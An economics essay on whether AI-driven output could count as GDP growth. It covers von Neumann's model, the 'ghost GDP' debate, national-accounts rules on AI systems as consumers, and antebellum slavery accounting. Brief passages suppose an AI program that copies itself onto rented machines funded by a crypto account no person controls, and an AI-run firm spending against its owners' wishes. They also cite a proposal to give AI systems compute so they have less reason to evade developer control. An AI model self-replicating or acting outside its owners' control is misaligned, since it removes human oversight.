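Tugan-Baranovsky's scheme had no prices, so it could not show that anyone would make a profit by following it. In 1937, the mathematician John von Neumann published a model that filled this gap. In his model, each production process turns certain quantities of goods into other quantities a year later. Workers receive only the necessities of life, which count as an input, like fuel. The owners reinvest the rest.

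Von Neumann proved that such an economy has a set of prices and proportions at which all its goods can grow together at one constant rate. This rate is the fastest the economy can sustain, and it equals the interest rate. Any good the economy produces in excess has a price of zero, and nobody uses a process that would lose money.

Suppose that 100 machines and 10 units of workers' food become 150 machines and 15 units of food a year later. The economy can grow by 50% a year if the supply of workers is unlimited, as von Neumann assumed. If each machine and each unit of food has a price of one, the surplus is 50 machines and 5 units of food, or 55. National accountants would also count the 10 units of food that workers ate as consumption, so they would put net product at 65. Both figures grow by 50% a year, so the choice between them affects the level of output but not its growth, as with the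 treatment of short-lived machines in GDP.

If robots replaced the workers in von Neumann's model, electricity and spare parts would take the place of food, and the model would include no human consumption. There would still be prices at which every machine would sell, so Tugan-Baranovsky was right that such growth is logically possible in a market economy. But von Neumann assumed that owners reinvest the whole surplus, and his proof doesn't explain why they would.

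### Who would go on buying machines?

In most economic models, people build machines to consume more later. The capitalists in Fornaro and Wolf's model also enjoy wealth for its own sake, and they save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Earlier research found that this describes the richest 1% of Americans well. Even these capitalists don't let their wealth grow without limit relative to what they consume. In the example of the 100 machines, the ratio of machines to consumption rises from 10 to 49 in four years and keeps rising, so the machines' owners must have a much stronger taste for accumulation than the capitalists in the model.

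Owners like that might come to dominate an economy even if they were few at first. On his podcast, Patel argued that people who reinvest their wealth get richer than people who spend it. He gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who could take dividends from his Meta shares and spend them but would rather have the company build more data centres. Trammell agreed that people who never stop wanting more capital would end up with most of the wealth. He thinks such people already exist but haven't taken over the economy because they die, and then their children squander the money or their foundations spend it.

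Imas, the other guest, thought people's preferences don't usually work this way. The rich often want admiration, and in the past many built libraries. They would also consume more if the return on new machines fell. He granted that a person who valued accumulation for its own sake would behave as Patel described, and he had no answer to the suggestion that a few such people might be enough.

An AI-run firm could have the same effect even if its owners had no unusual preferences. It would only have to spend its profits on equipment, and its shareholders would have to let it. The equipment would count as the firm's investment, so the AI systems making the decisions wouldn't need to be consumers or own anything.

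### "Ghost GDP"

In February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* with the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah. The paper gave a name to the suspicion that output like this is unreal. It is written as a memo from June 2028 and describes itself as "a scenario, not a prediction". In the scenario, AI replaces white-collar workers, unemployment passes 10%, and the owners of compute become very rich.

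The memo calls the result "ghost GDP", which it defines as output that appears in national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy" (quoted in Brady, 2026, *The viral 'Ghost GDP' essay predicting a devastating AI doom loop*). The reasoning is that machines spend nothing on discretionary goods (see also Fortune, 2026). Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, says the memo spread so widely that it may have contributed to an 800-point fall in the Dow Jones share index the following Monday.

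Taken literally, the definition describes something impossible. GDP equals both spending on final output and the income that production generates. Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, uses this identity to argue against the memo. If a cluster of chips in North Dakota does the work of 10,000 office workers, as in the memo's example, someone owns the cluster and earns the revenue. A fall in workers' share of income from 56% to 46% would be a very large change, but the money would go to owners of capital, who would spend or save it.

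The trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) made the same point from the spending side. If real GDP rises, at least one of consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must be rising too.

Suppose an economy has consumption of 80 and investment of 20, with no government or foreign trade. Workers then lose their jobs to AI, and consumption falls by 30.

| | Before | Investment boom | Slump |
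|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Investment | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| GDP | 100 | 110 | 70 |

With consumption at 50, GDP falls to 70 if investment stays at 20, or rises to 110 if companies invest 40 more. Ghost GDP would require a GDP of 110 with investment still at 20, which is impossible because consumption and investment would total only 70.

Unsold goods are the closest thing to ghost GDP. If factories in the slump went on producing 110 for a while, statisticians would record the unsold 40 as investment in inventories, and GDP would include output that nobody had bought. This couldn't last, since companies cut production when their warehouses fill up. It also couldn't happen with most AI services, because a data centre can't store unused computing time, and an idle chip produces no output to record.

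The identity doesn't rule out everything in the memo, however. Consumption can collapse while investment booms, as in the middle column of the table, although Albrecht objects that the memo requires both and never resolves the tension between them. He also cites another critic, Steinberg, who remarks that investing in AI only makes sense if there is income to buy what the AI produces. Kautsky would have agreed with Steinberg. In the example of the 100 machines, though, the machines' owners have plenty of such income, and they spend most of it on more machines.

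Albrecht also cites the growing trade among AI agents in the memo's scenario as a sign of new economic activity. Much of that trade would be in intermediate inputs, which would add to GDP only through what the buyers produced with them.

If "ghost GDP" means anything sensible, it means output that counts in GDP as investment but never leads to anything people consume. Such output does circulate, but only among companies and their owners.

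### Could weak demand stop the growth?

The memo also makes the more ordinary claim that workers who lose their jobs will spend less and that this will cause a recession. The identity can't settle this, because it holds in a slump as well as in a boom. Most of the economists who replied thought this claim was wrong too, but their reasons were about how people and companies behave.

Tyler Cowen argued in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) that extra production generates the income to buy it, which is known as Say's law. He added that prices would fall and that wonderful new products would tempt even people who had lost their jobs to spend. He also reasoned that most people must be able to afford a great deal in such a world, since AI companies' revenue would otherwise have no source. That last step doesn't follow, because the revenue could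 come from other AI companies and their owners, as it does when machines mostly make machines. Even if Say's law guarantees buyers for the output, they need not be the general public.

Krugman accepted that investors and workers who lost out to AI would cut their spending, but said that higher productivity would also lower prices, so everyone else could buy more. He could think of no case in which new technology had caused a general economic crisis by disrupting an industry. He saw a recession as possible only if the losers had large debts and had to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs, and he found no evidence for that.

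Brad DeLong was more dismissive, saying in a comment in Josh Barro's newsletter *Very Serious* that nothing in the memo explains why productivity gains that raise most people's real incomes would make consumption collapse. But in the memo's scenario, most people's real incomes don't rise. Noah Smith makes a fairer complaint in his Noahpinion post *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*. He points out that the memo has no explicit model of the economy, which makes it hard to tell why the crash happens. Smith saw two vaguely plausible ways for an AI boom to end in a crash, but thought neither very likely.

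About a month before the memo appeared, Imas had modeled such a crash to work out what it would take for AI to shrink the economy. He begins with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners. Each owner is full after 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. If machines take over both jobs, the workers have no income and total demand is 200 units a day. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but nobody would buy the rest, so most of the machines sit idle.

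His formal model depends on how much of each extra dollar people spend. In his numerical example, workers spend 90 cents and owners spend 20 cents. Workers receive 60% of income at first, so the average is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62 cents. People also spend a basic 38 regardless of income. If companies produce only what consumers buy, output is

38 ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 100

AI then cuts the workers' share of income to 5%, and the average falls to 23.5 cents. Lower prices raise basic spending only slightly, to about 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output becomes

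40 ÷ (1 − 0.235) ≈ 52

Output falls by 48% even though the economy could now produce far more than before. GDP would fall by the same amount, since weak demand shows up in the accounts as low output.

This version of the model leaves out investment. When Imas adds it, the owners' savings can make up for the workers' lost spending, but only if investment rises from 15% of output to more than 50%. He considers this unrealistic unless profitable investments become much more plentiful. Normally interest rates would fall until companies wanted to invest the savings, but rates may reach a floor before that happens. In that case output drops to about 37 and the stock of machines shrinks.

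With the 100 machines, by contrast, investment starts at 90% of output and GDP grows by 70%. People buy little in both economies. The difference is that the owners of the 100 machines want more machines, either for their own sake or for what they might do with them later, while the island's owners have no use for another machine because it would only catch more fish or pick more coconuts.

On the podcast, Patel thought it absurd that people with human-level AI would stop investing in data centres. Imas agreed that the economy was unlikely to shrink, and said this was the point of his essay. He argues in the essay that people keep finding new things to want, such as air conditioning and video games, and that governments would probably step in before output fell. Citadel Securities similarly concluded that a lasting slump would happen only if AI replaced nearly all labour, governments did nothing,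 and hardly any new investment absorbed the savings.

Output can also shrink because people save too little. Imas describes "Robots Are Us", a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which automation lowers wages and workers can no longer save. The stock of capital then gradually shrinks, and later generations are worse off. An economy with low wages can therefore grow explosively only if someone other than workers saves.

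Fornaro and Wolf take the risk of a slump more seriously than the memo's critics do, but they don't predict one. In their model, each company automates to cut its costs and ignores the effect on other companies' sales. This shifts income from workers, who spend all they earn, to capitalists, who save some of theirs. If central banks and governments do nothing, consumption falls. Companies then expect weak sales and invest less, so output falls even as productivity rises.

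The outcome changes if the central bank keeps the economy at full employment. It may struggle to do so, because automation at first makes inflation worse, and later interest rates may need to fall below zero. Fornaro and Wolf therefore suggest that governments also subsidise employment or cut taxes on labour. If these policies work, a boom follows, beginning with investment in machines. Workers' consumption rises later, because total output grows enough to more than offset their smaller share of it.

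## Can an AI system be a final consumer?

Under current rules, no AI system can be a final consumer. Only households, governments, central banks and non-profit bodies that serve households can be, and a household consists of people. This rule causes little trouble for most of what an AI-run firm buys, because the firm either uses the purchase to make something it sells or keeps it as an asset. Spending that yields nothing to sell or keep is harder to classify.

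Suppose an AI-run firm spends 40 in a year renting compute from a data centre to calculate digits of pi, which it then deletes. No person wanted the digits. The firm owns the data centre, so it gets its money back as dividends and can afford to carry on. The data centre has spare machines and, for simplicity, buys no inputs. The rest of the economy produces goods and services worth 100 for people.

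The data centre's value added is 40. If statisticians treat the compute as an intermediate input, the firm has a cost and no output, so its value added is minus 40 and GDP is 100. If they treat the compute as the firm's consumption, they subtract nothing and GDP is 140. The firm then doubles its spending each year, at constant prices.

| Year | Compute for pi | Other output | GDP if compute is an input | GDP if compute is consumption | Growth if consumption |
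|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 140 | – |
| 2 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 180 | 29% |
| 3 | 160 | 100 | 100 | 260 | 44% |

The economy doesn't grow if the compute counts as an input, but if it counts as consumption, growth passes Davidson's 30% threshold in the third year. Growth speeds up because compute's share of spending rises, from 29% in the first year to 44% in the second.

The classification of the machines that wore out within a year affected the level of GDP but not its growth rate, because everything grew at the same rate. Here only the compute grows, so whether GDP grows at all depends on how the compute is classified.

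If the data centre ran out of spare machines, it would have to buy more chips, and those would count as investment whether the compute is treated as an input or as final consumption. Treating it as an input therefore keeps the calculation out of GDP, but GDP still includes the machines that do it.

### Could the firm call it research?

The 40 would also count toward GDP if it were investment. The United Nations' draft chapter on production describes research and development as systematic creative work that adds to the stock of knowledge and uses it to find new products or better ways of making things. If statisticians accepted the digits of pi as research, they would record capital formation of 40, and GDP would be 140, the same as if the 40 were consumption.

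They probably wouldn't accept it. An asset must be able to bring its owner an economic benefit. For this reason, the United Nations' draft chapter on assets excludes known mineral deposits that nobody could profitably mine in the foreseeable future. Under the 2008 edition of the standard, research that brings its owner no economic benefit is not a fixed asset, and its cost is an intermediate input. The United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025) keeps the basic framework of the 2008 edition, so this rule presumably still holds.

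The 2008 edition allowed statisticians to value research at cost, including unsuccessful projects. If a drug company spends 40 on compute and finds no drug, it has still invested 40, because it was looking for something it could sell. The drug company and the pi firm both end the year with nothing useful, but only the drug company's spending adds to GDP. So statisticians already classify spending partly by its purpose.

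Things that hold their value are also an odd exception. When a company buys "valuables", such as gold, antiques and paintings, the purchase counts as capital formation. According to the draft chapter on assets, pension funds have bought old master paintings when financial markets were volatile. If the AI-run firm spent its 40 on new paintings and hung them in a locked room, GDP would be 140, provided the art market recognised them as works of art, but if it paid musicians 40 to play in the same room, GDP would be 100.

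### Who counts as a consumer under the rules?

The same calculation of pi can count or not count depending on who pays for it.

| Buyer of the 40 of compute | Classification | GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Company that keeps nothing | Intermediate input | 100 |
| Company that hopes to profit from the research | Capital formation | 140 |
| Person who enjoys mathematics | Household consumption | 140 |
| Foreign company | Export | 140 |

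In the last row, if the foreign company keeps nothing, the 40 is an intermediate input in its own country and lowers GDP there by 40, so the calculation adds nothing to gross world product.

The rules on who can buy what depend on the idea of an institutional unit. The United Nations' *Residence, institutional units and sectors, economic territory and residence*, another draft chapter of the 2025 SNA, describes this as a unit that can own assets, owe debts and be held legally responsible for its economic decisions. It also has a full set of accounts, or could sensibly have one. The two kinds are households, which consist of natural persons (the legal term for human beings), and legal or social entities, such as companies, non-profit bodies and government departments. The chapter describes consumption as satisfying "human wants or needs".

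When somebody owns an AI system, the compute it uses is the owner's purchase. Statisticians already treat animals this way, so a dog is not the consumer of the food it eats. The food is household consumption when a family buys it for its dog, and an intermediate input when a security company buys it for a guard dog.

Giving an AI system legal personality wouldn't make it a consumer either. It could then own the data centre, borrow money and answer for its decisions in court, and so meet the draft's criteria for an institutional unit. But it would be a legal entity, like a company, so its purchases would still count as inputs or investment, as they did when it only ran the firm.

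A baby, by contrast, signs no contracts and makes no economic decisions, yet its food counts as consumption. The draft treats the whole household as the unit partly because its members own things and decide on spending jointly. It also treats people who live together for long periods in prisons and retirement homes, and have little say over economic matters, as a single household. Legal and economic independence is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for being a consumer, and the baby differs from the company in being human.

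An AI system without an owner is harder to classify. Suppose a program copies itself onto rented machines and pays for them from a cryptocurrency account that no person controls. The draft rule that keeps wild fish stocks out of GDP covers "a purely natural process without any human involvement or direction", which doesn't clearly describe a program that people wrote. But production also needs an institutional unit responsible for it, and if there isn't one, nothing the program makes for itself would count towards GDP.

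The data centre, however, is a registered company that has sold compute worth 40. Statisticians have to record a use for that output, or supply and demand won't match. They would probably treat the program as a company. They already create artificial units when the accounts need them. If a foreigner owns land, for example, they invent a "notional resident unit" to hold it. The draft also recognises entities whose existence is accepted by society. If the program counted as a company, the compute would be an input and GDP would be 100.

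Cryptocurrency miners validate transactions by running machines that solve puzzles whose answers have no other use. The draft counts this work as a service and values it at the fees the miners receive plus the new coins. It names the owners of existing coins, in whatever country they live, as the consumers, because validation makes their coins more useful. A computation can therefore count as output even if nobody wants its answer, as long as somebody benefits from the work, which is not true of the deleted digits of pi.

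These rules settle what statisticians should record today. They don't give a reason for limiting consumption to people, and a future edition of the standard could drop the word "human". Anyone proposing that change would need to argue that some AI systems resemble human consumers in a way that matters.

### Does it matter what the spending is for?

One such argument starts from the purpose of the spending. Two people debated it in the comments under Steven Byrnes's *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025). Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks economists are wrong to treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people, as ordinary machinery. He compares it to a new intelligent species.

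A reader objected that extra demand in an AGI economy must come from somewhere. Byrnes replied that a growing population of AGIs would increase both demand and production, as a growing human population does. David Stinson, a commenter, countered that people are capable of final consumption, which he described as having "a reward function that does not involve making more money later". He asked how an AI would do that.

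Byrnes answered that people also spend money on ambitious projects. By his account, Jeff Bezos founded Amazon to pay for his rocket company, Blue Origin, and now puts about $2 billion a year into it. The economy wouldn't collapse if everybody spent their spare cash on rockets instead of films and fast cars. AGIs might not care about films, but they could have aims such as curing cancer or building galaxy-scale paperclip factories. Byrnes concluded that the number of AGIs could then grow exponentially, just as it could if they wanted what people want.

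Stinson thought this missed the point, because spending is final because of the intention behind it, not the type of good. Buying rockets can be final spending if people use their own money and expect nothing back. If every large listed company announced it was putting all its funds into rockets, banks and bondholders would have to revalue everything they had lent, and the result would look like an economic collapse.

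The best case for Stinson's view is that intentions help to predict whether spending will continue. A person can spend 40 a year on a hobby for as long as their income lasts, but a company that spends 40 a year in the hope of a return must eventually earn one or stop. Stinson wanted this year's GDP to bear some relation to next year's, and a measure that mixed the two kinds of spending would be a worse guide. If the pi firm had borrowed the money from lenders who thought its research was saleable, its spending would end when they learned otherwise. Because the firm uses its own dividends, the spending can continue.

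Ireland's Central Statistics Office similarly explains that consumption is intermediate only if a producer uses it to make something else, while services that directly satisfy final needs or wants are final. By this description, the compute used to calculate pi isn't an intermediate input, because it isn't used to make anything else. But it isn't final consumption either, because the buyer is a company. Statisticians count it as an intermediate input mainly because that is how they classify a company's running costs.

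In his last reply, Byrnes said he cared a great deal whether AGIs were making cancer cures or paperclips, because he would rather live in the world with the cures, but he couldn't see why it should matter whether their purchases were final. He compared the question to slavery. Slaveholders' purchases of food for enslaved people presumably counted as an input, he said, like petrol for a tractor. If a legally different system replaced slavery but worked the same way in practice, the food would become final consumption and GDP would jump. He proposed asking directly how many AGIs there are and what they are doing.

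The pi example partly supports him. The data centre does four times as much computing in the third year as in the first, whichever GDP column one reads. Someone planning the electricity supply, or worried about how much of the world's resources AI systems control, needs the compute figures and can ignore the classification. One can even state the facts that concern Stinson, such as who owns the money and what they expect from it, without using the word "final".

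But some questions are about GDP itself. The bet on US growth depends on what the Bureau of Economic Analysis records, and so would a forecast of 30% growth. Byrnes's comparison also involves a single jump in the level of GDP. Statisticians can keep such a jump from distorting growth by revising the figures for earlier years, as they did in the US in 2013 when they began to count research as investment. Revising earlier years wouldn't help with the pi firm, because its spending doubles each year, so counting it as consumption raises growth in every year.

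A different problem with Stinson's view is that a program can easily have a goal other than making money. Developers train a chess program to win games, for example, but few people would say that it consumes electricity in the way a household does. Stinson also suggested a stricter condition, that AI systems would matter separately only if their spending preferences were "completely disconnected from those of their human owners", which he called "analignment". If an AI's spending serves its owners, its gains and losses are theirs, so one may as well count the owners. He was open to treating AI systems as economic actors in their own right, but wanted evidence that they made spending decisions independently.

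An AI-run firm that calculated pi against its shareholders' wishes might satisfy that condition, but so might a firm whose faulty purchasing software ordered 40 of compute every year by mistake. Nobody would call the software a consumer, so independence from the owners can't be enough. A further condition could be that the system pursues a goal of its own, but the chess program also has a goal.

### Does the AI system benefit?

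A consumer usually benefits from what it consumes. The United Nations' draft definition of a consumption good refers to "the direct satisfaction of individual needs (or wants)". If an AI system could be better or worse off, and the compute it bought made it better off, the case for counting its spending as final consumption would be much like the case for counting a person's spending on a concert ticket.

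The philosophers Robert Long and Jeff Sebo and their colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have the kind of agency that gives them interests. They did not claim that any system definitely has them. Their argument gives AI companies a good reason to investigate whether their systems have interests, but it gives statisticians no way to tell whose spending to count as final consumption.

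An AI's reward, the score that developers use to train it, can't stand in for happiness. A high score shows that a system has done what its developers rewarded, which it can do whether or not it feels anything. *Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?*, an essay on the future of post-human minds, considers treating reward as happiness and notes that a machine built only to make paperclips would then be capable of pleasure and pain. The essay also raises the possibility that such a machine's life would have neither positive nor negative value.

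Purchases are no better as evidence that a system has a welfare. They show that it can pay and that its design leads it to choose one thing over another. The software that runs an index fund buys shares every day, and it would buy them in the same way if it had no experiences. Nor does a lack of purchases show a lack of welfare, since babies and dogs buy nothing and almost certainly have a welfare.

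"Consumer" also has a looser meaning, and can refer to any buyer whose spending influences what gets produced. The Effective Altruism Forum post *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement* points out that human consumers now determine what the economy produces, and says that AI systems could become consumers too. This might well happen if AI systems controlled enough money, because companies would make what those systems paid for, even if none of the systems had any feelings.

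The looser and stricter meanings can give different results in a company's accounts, as a proposal from the AI safety group Redwood Research shows. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests that developers should give AI systems some of the things they want that are easy to provide, so that the systems have less reason to evade their developers' control. It compares such wants to hunger. Most people would lie or steal if that were the only way to eat, so stable societies let their members meet basic needs by cooperating.

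Suppose an AI lab followed this advice and gave a model 40 of compute a year to use as it liked. Statisticians would record the compute as a cost of running the model, like oil for an engine. If the lab spent 40 on free lunches for its staff as part of their pay, they would record the lunches as household consumption. Both help keep the recipient cooperative. If the model has wellbeing, it is hard to justify treating the compute and the lunches differently, but if it has none, the comparison with oil is correct.

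Even good evidence that AI systems have welfare wouldn't oblige statisticians to count them as consumers. People have far better evidence that dogs can suffer, yet statisticians treat dog food as consumed by the owner. If a government spent money on the welfare of AI systems because its citizens cared about them, this would presumably count as government consumption on the citizens' behalf. GDP also leaves out much that is good for people, such as unpaid care for children and the sick. According to the draft chapter on production, national accounts are not "simply, or even primarily" meant to measure welfare.

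### Counting AI households

If the standard changed and statisticians began to treat some AI systems as households, they would have to decide what those households consumed. An AI household that rented compute worth 40 would add 40 to GDP. If it bought its own chips instead, GDP would include the chips in the year of purchase and the electricity every year, but not the computing, because GDP excludes services that households produce for themselves, such as cooking and cleaning. Two identical systems could therefore add different amounts to GDP in the same year because one rents and the other owns.

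Housing is an exception. Statisticians estimate what homeowners would pay in rent and count it as a service the owners provide to themselves. Someone could argue that chips are an AI's home and that GDP should include an estimated rent for them, and nothing in the current rules would settle the argument.

GDP per person would be even harder to measure. The draft defines population as the natural persons resident in a country. Suppose the pi economy has 100 people and the AI-run firm's 40 counts as consumption, making GDP 140. GDP per person is 1.4 if only people count. If each copy of the AI system also counts as a resident, the figure falls to 0.7 with 100 copies and about 0.13 with 1,000. A company could start or stop thousands of copies within an hour. The parties to the bet on US growth avoided this problem by agreeing to count only humans.

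### Models in which machines use the output

Some economists have modelled economies in which AI systems use output for themselves, without deciding whether the systems are consumers in the statisticians' sense. In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2019), Anton Korinek describes humans and AI systems in the same terms. Both supply services, behave in some definite way, and "absorb" scarce resources. In the extreme case, AI systems produce and absorb large amounts of output and humans play no part. Korinek uses this case to reject the idea that an economy needs human demand to keep going. Byrnes made much the same argument with his paperclip factories.

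In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025), Korinek and Lee Lockwood examine what this would mean for taxes. Governments now raise most of their money by taxing people's wages and spending. If autonomous AGI systems produced most of the value and absorbed a growing share of it, a tax on human consumption might no longer raise enough. They treat taxing the systems as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a growing stock. The best tax rate then depends on how much more people value benefits now than later.

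Suppose AGI systems own capital of 100, which grows by 20% a year before tax. If the government takes all the growth, people receive 20 every year. If it takes 5% of the capital each year, people receive only 5 at first, but the capital still grows by 15% a year. The yearly payment passes 20 in the eleventh year and keeps rising, so patient people would choose the lower tax.

In this approach, what the systems absorb matters because people could have had that output instead, so nobody needs to know whether the systems enjoy it. Absorption is therefore a useful measure of how resources divide between people and machines, but statisticians couldn't simply add it to GDP, because that would count some output twice. If an AI system absorbs compute to write software for households, the price of the software already includes the compute, just as the price of bread includes the flour.

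The same objection applies to human workers, whose lunches also keep them working. Statisticians count those lunches in full because they regard feeding people as a purpose of the economy as well as a cost of production. Economic historians have had to decide whether to also count the food of enslaved people in full, though slave owners treated it purely as a cost.

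## How have economic historians counted the upkeep of enslaved people?

Economic historians' conventional estimates of US output before the Civil War treat enslaved people's food, clothing and shelter as consumption, like anyone else's. An alternative set of estimates for the same economy and years treats these goods as an input to production, like feed for a mule.

The economic historian Robert Gallman made the conventional estimates, and his fellow historian Richard Sutch adapted them to what he called the "slave-economy concept". Both measured gross national product (GNP), which is GDP plus net income from abroad. GNP differed little from GDP at the time.

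The idea behind the alternative came from Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income statistics and Gallman's teacher. According to Rhode and Sutch's *Estimates of National Product Before 1929*, Kuznets hinted that enslaved people were like "tools", which would make their consumption an intermediate input. Rhode and Sutch expect this view to offend modern readers, and they defend it only as a description of the economy's rules, under which enslaved people were assets who could not choose their work or what they consumed.

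### From one measure to the other

Suppose an economy has 60 free people and 40 enslaved people. Each free person consumes $100 a year, and each enslaved person $30. The economy also produces $800 of new buildings and tools. Over the year the enslaved population grows, and the market value of the increase is $400.

| | Conventional measure | Slave-economy concept |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption by free people | $6,000 | $6,000 |
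| Consumption by enslaved people | $1,200 | – |
| New buildings and tools | $800 | $800 |
| Increase in the enslaved population | – | $400 |
| **Output** | **$8,000** | **$7,200** |
| People counted | 100 | 60 |
| Output per person counted | $80 | $120 |

To get from the left column to the right, the statistician first subtracts what enslaved people consume, as she would subtract a baker's flour. She then adds the $400 as capital formation, because an owner who held more enslaved people at the end of the year was richer, just as a farmer is with a larger herd. Capital formation's share of output rises from 10% to 17%. Finally, she divides output among the free people only, because this concept counts only them as consumers. Sutch's *Gross national product* follows the same steps in a table for 1834 to 1859.

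Suppose that a law frees everyone at the end of the year, and that they all keep doing the same work and consuming the same goods. Production does not change, so conventional output stays at $8,000. Under the slave-economy concept, output rises 11%, from $7,200 to $8,000, and output per person counted falls by a third, from $120 to $80.

Steven Byrnes had a jump like this in mind when he compared AI systems to enslaved workers, although Gallman's figures would not show it.

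### Output from 1834 to 1859

Rhode and Sutch put average living standards in 1859 at $146 a year for free people and $29.45 for enslaved people, in 1860 prices. Enslaved people made up about 13% of the population, so the average for everyone was about $131. Leaving enslaved people out therefore raises the average by about 11%.

GNP per person grew by about 1.7% a year on either measure, or around 50% over the 25 years. The share of output that went into capital formation differs more between the two measures, according to figures in Sutch's *The Economics of African American Slavery* (2018).

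| Decade | Gallman's estimates, as revised | Slave-economy concept |
|---|---|---|
| 1839–1849 | 10.8% | 14.0% |
| 1844–1854 | 13.0% | 14.9% |
| 1849–1859 | 14.7% | 16.2% |

These shares also show roughly how much the two measures of total output differ. Enslaved people's consumption came to about 3% of GNP in the 1850s. For capital formation to rise from 14.7% to 16.2% of output, the yearly increase in the enslaved population must have been worth a little over 1% of GNP. Subtracting the consumption and adding the population increase lowers total output by about 2%.

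An item that small can't change the growth rate much. If 3% of output grew by 10% a year and the rest by 2%, counting the faster-growing part would raise total growth only from 2% to 2.2%. If that part were half of output, total growth would be 6%. The upkeep of AI systems could become that large a share of a machine economy, so we can't infer what would happen there from the close agreement between the American growth rates.

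The long-run growth rate is also more reliable than the figures for single years. Gallman had good data only for census years and a few others, and filled the gaps with whatever partial series he could find. He never published the annual figures himself. In *Gallman's Annual Output Series for the United States, 1834-1909*, Rhode (2002) asks anyone who uses the annual figures to state that Gallman did not construct them for year-by-year analysis.

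### The owner's account and the nation's

Engerman's *Some Considerations Relating to Property Rights in Man* (1973) distinguishes an owner's welfare, which includes the income from the resources he owns, from national income, which includes the final consumption of the entire population. If a plantation owner spent $30 on an enslaved worker's food, it is correct both to subtract the $30 from the owner's income and to count it in national income as part of the population's consumption.

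In 1958, Alfred Conrad and John Meyer calculated the owner's costs and returns to find out whether slavery was profitable. As Sutch describes, they treated food, clothing and medical care as costs of growing cotton, along with land and overseers' wages. For men, they counted only cotton as the product, and the return in a typical case was 4.5 to 6.5% a year. For women, they also counted children, whom they called "an intermediate good" and whom the owner could sell or keep. They estimated the return for women at 7 to 8%.

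The slave-economy concept extends this account to all owners as a group. Rhode and Sutch recommend it for studying saving and capital formation, but they recommend Gallman's definition for measuring the well-being of everyone in the country.

Sutch gives an example of its use for studying saving. Capital formation rose from 14.7% of GNP in the 1850s to 22.1% in the decade from 1869. To explain the rise, he and Roger Ransom argue that people save until they have enough wealth for emergencies and old age. Southern owners held much of that wealth in enslaved people, so they had less reason to invest in factories. Emancipation wiped out this wealth, and they began to save in other forms.

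Under the slave-economy concept, the jump is from 16.2% to 22.1%. So about a fifth of the conventional jump arises because Gallman's figures leave out one of the ways owners had been saving. The rest needs another explanation, and Sutch says his is only partial.

Emancipation destroyed the owners' wealth, but the people whose labour had produced the income were still there and now controlled that labour themselves. This made the wealth an odd asset, unlike a factory, whose output the country loses when a fire destroys it.

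### Comparing South and North

The choice of whom to count matters much more when comparing regions, because nearly all enslaved people lived in the South. In the 1960s Stanley Engerman compared incomes in the North and South to challenge the view that slavery had made the Southern economy stagnate. The following figures, which Sutch reports in 1860 prices, are for income per person, with enslaved people included in the population.

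| Region | Income per person, 1840 | Income per person, 1860 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | $109 | $141 | 1.30% |
| South, without Texas | $72 | $96 | 1.45% |

On this basis the South was 32% poorer than the North in 1860. A little over a third of Southerners were enslaved, and they grew most of the region's cotton. If each enslaved person consumed $29.45, the remaining income was roughly $135 per free person, about 4% below the North's average. Engerman's work likewise suggested that free white Southerners were not far behind Northerners. So the South was either much poorer than the North or nearly as rich, depending on whether the average includes enslaved people.

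The South's faster growth is less impressive than it looks because part of it came from owners and slave traders moving people to richer land in the west. Income per person grew by 1.21% a year in the South Atlantic states, 1.28% in the states from Kentucky to Mississippi, and 0.82% in Arkansas and Louisiana, all slower than the average for the whole South. The share of the South's population living in Arkansas and Louisiana, where income per person was about twice as high as in the other two areas, rose from under a tenth to nearly a fifth.

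Sutch points out that this growth meant nothing to people who stayed where they were. For many who moved, it was a catastrophe. He estimates that an enslaved teenager in Maryland in 1850 had a 12 to 16% chance of being sold to a trader within ten years. An enslaved person forced to leave her family for better cotton land raised average income even if she received no more than before.

The data may also overstate the South's growth. Sutch notes that the 1860 figure reflects an unusually good cotton crop. AIER, an American economic research institute, adds that the 1840 census was one of the worst conducted, which may have made the South's 1840 figure too low.

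### Counting the costs to enslaved people

Both measures leave out the harm enslaved people suffered from living and working under coercion, though Gallman's includes the food they ate. Hornbeck and Logan (2025), in *One Giant Leap*, try to put a value on that harm. They count it as a cost in what they call aggregate economic surplus, which is the value of output minus all the costs of producing it, whoever bears them.

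They estimate that an enslaved person's labour produced about $60 a year, half of which went on upkeep and half to the owner. A free person in Southern farming produced about $40, which was also roughly the cost to that person of doing the work, since free workers could refuse it. These figures are averages that include children. Let c be the yearly cost of slavery to an enslaved person. Emancipation then changes output by 40 − 60 and costs by 40 − c, so

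gain per person = (40 − 60) − (40 − c) = c − 60

Emancipation reduces output by $20 a person, but it produces a gain if slavery costs an enslaved person more than $60 a year.

Hornbeck and Logan estimate c in three ways. One uses the pay landowners offered after emancipation for work in gangs, the intensive system planters had used under slavery. Landowners offered about 2.5 times the normal rate, or $100, and few freed people accepted. Another adds $80 because enslaved people also did not control their hours outside work.

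The highest estimate uses the "value of a statistical life", which economists infer from the extra pay people require for dangerous jobs. If someone needs an extra 1.5 years' pay to accept an additional 1% risk of death, this value is 150 years' pay. With pay of $40 a year, that is $6,000, and 7% interest on it is $420 a year.

The economy had about 4 million enslaved people and a GDP of $4.17 billion, which gives the following gains.

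| Basis for the cost | Cost per person per year | Gain per person | Total gain relative to US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gang labour | $100 | $40 | 4% |
| Gang labour and lost time | $180 | $120 | 12% |
| Value of a statistical life | $420 | $360 | 35% |

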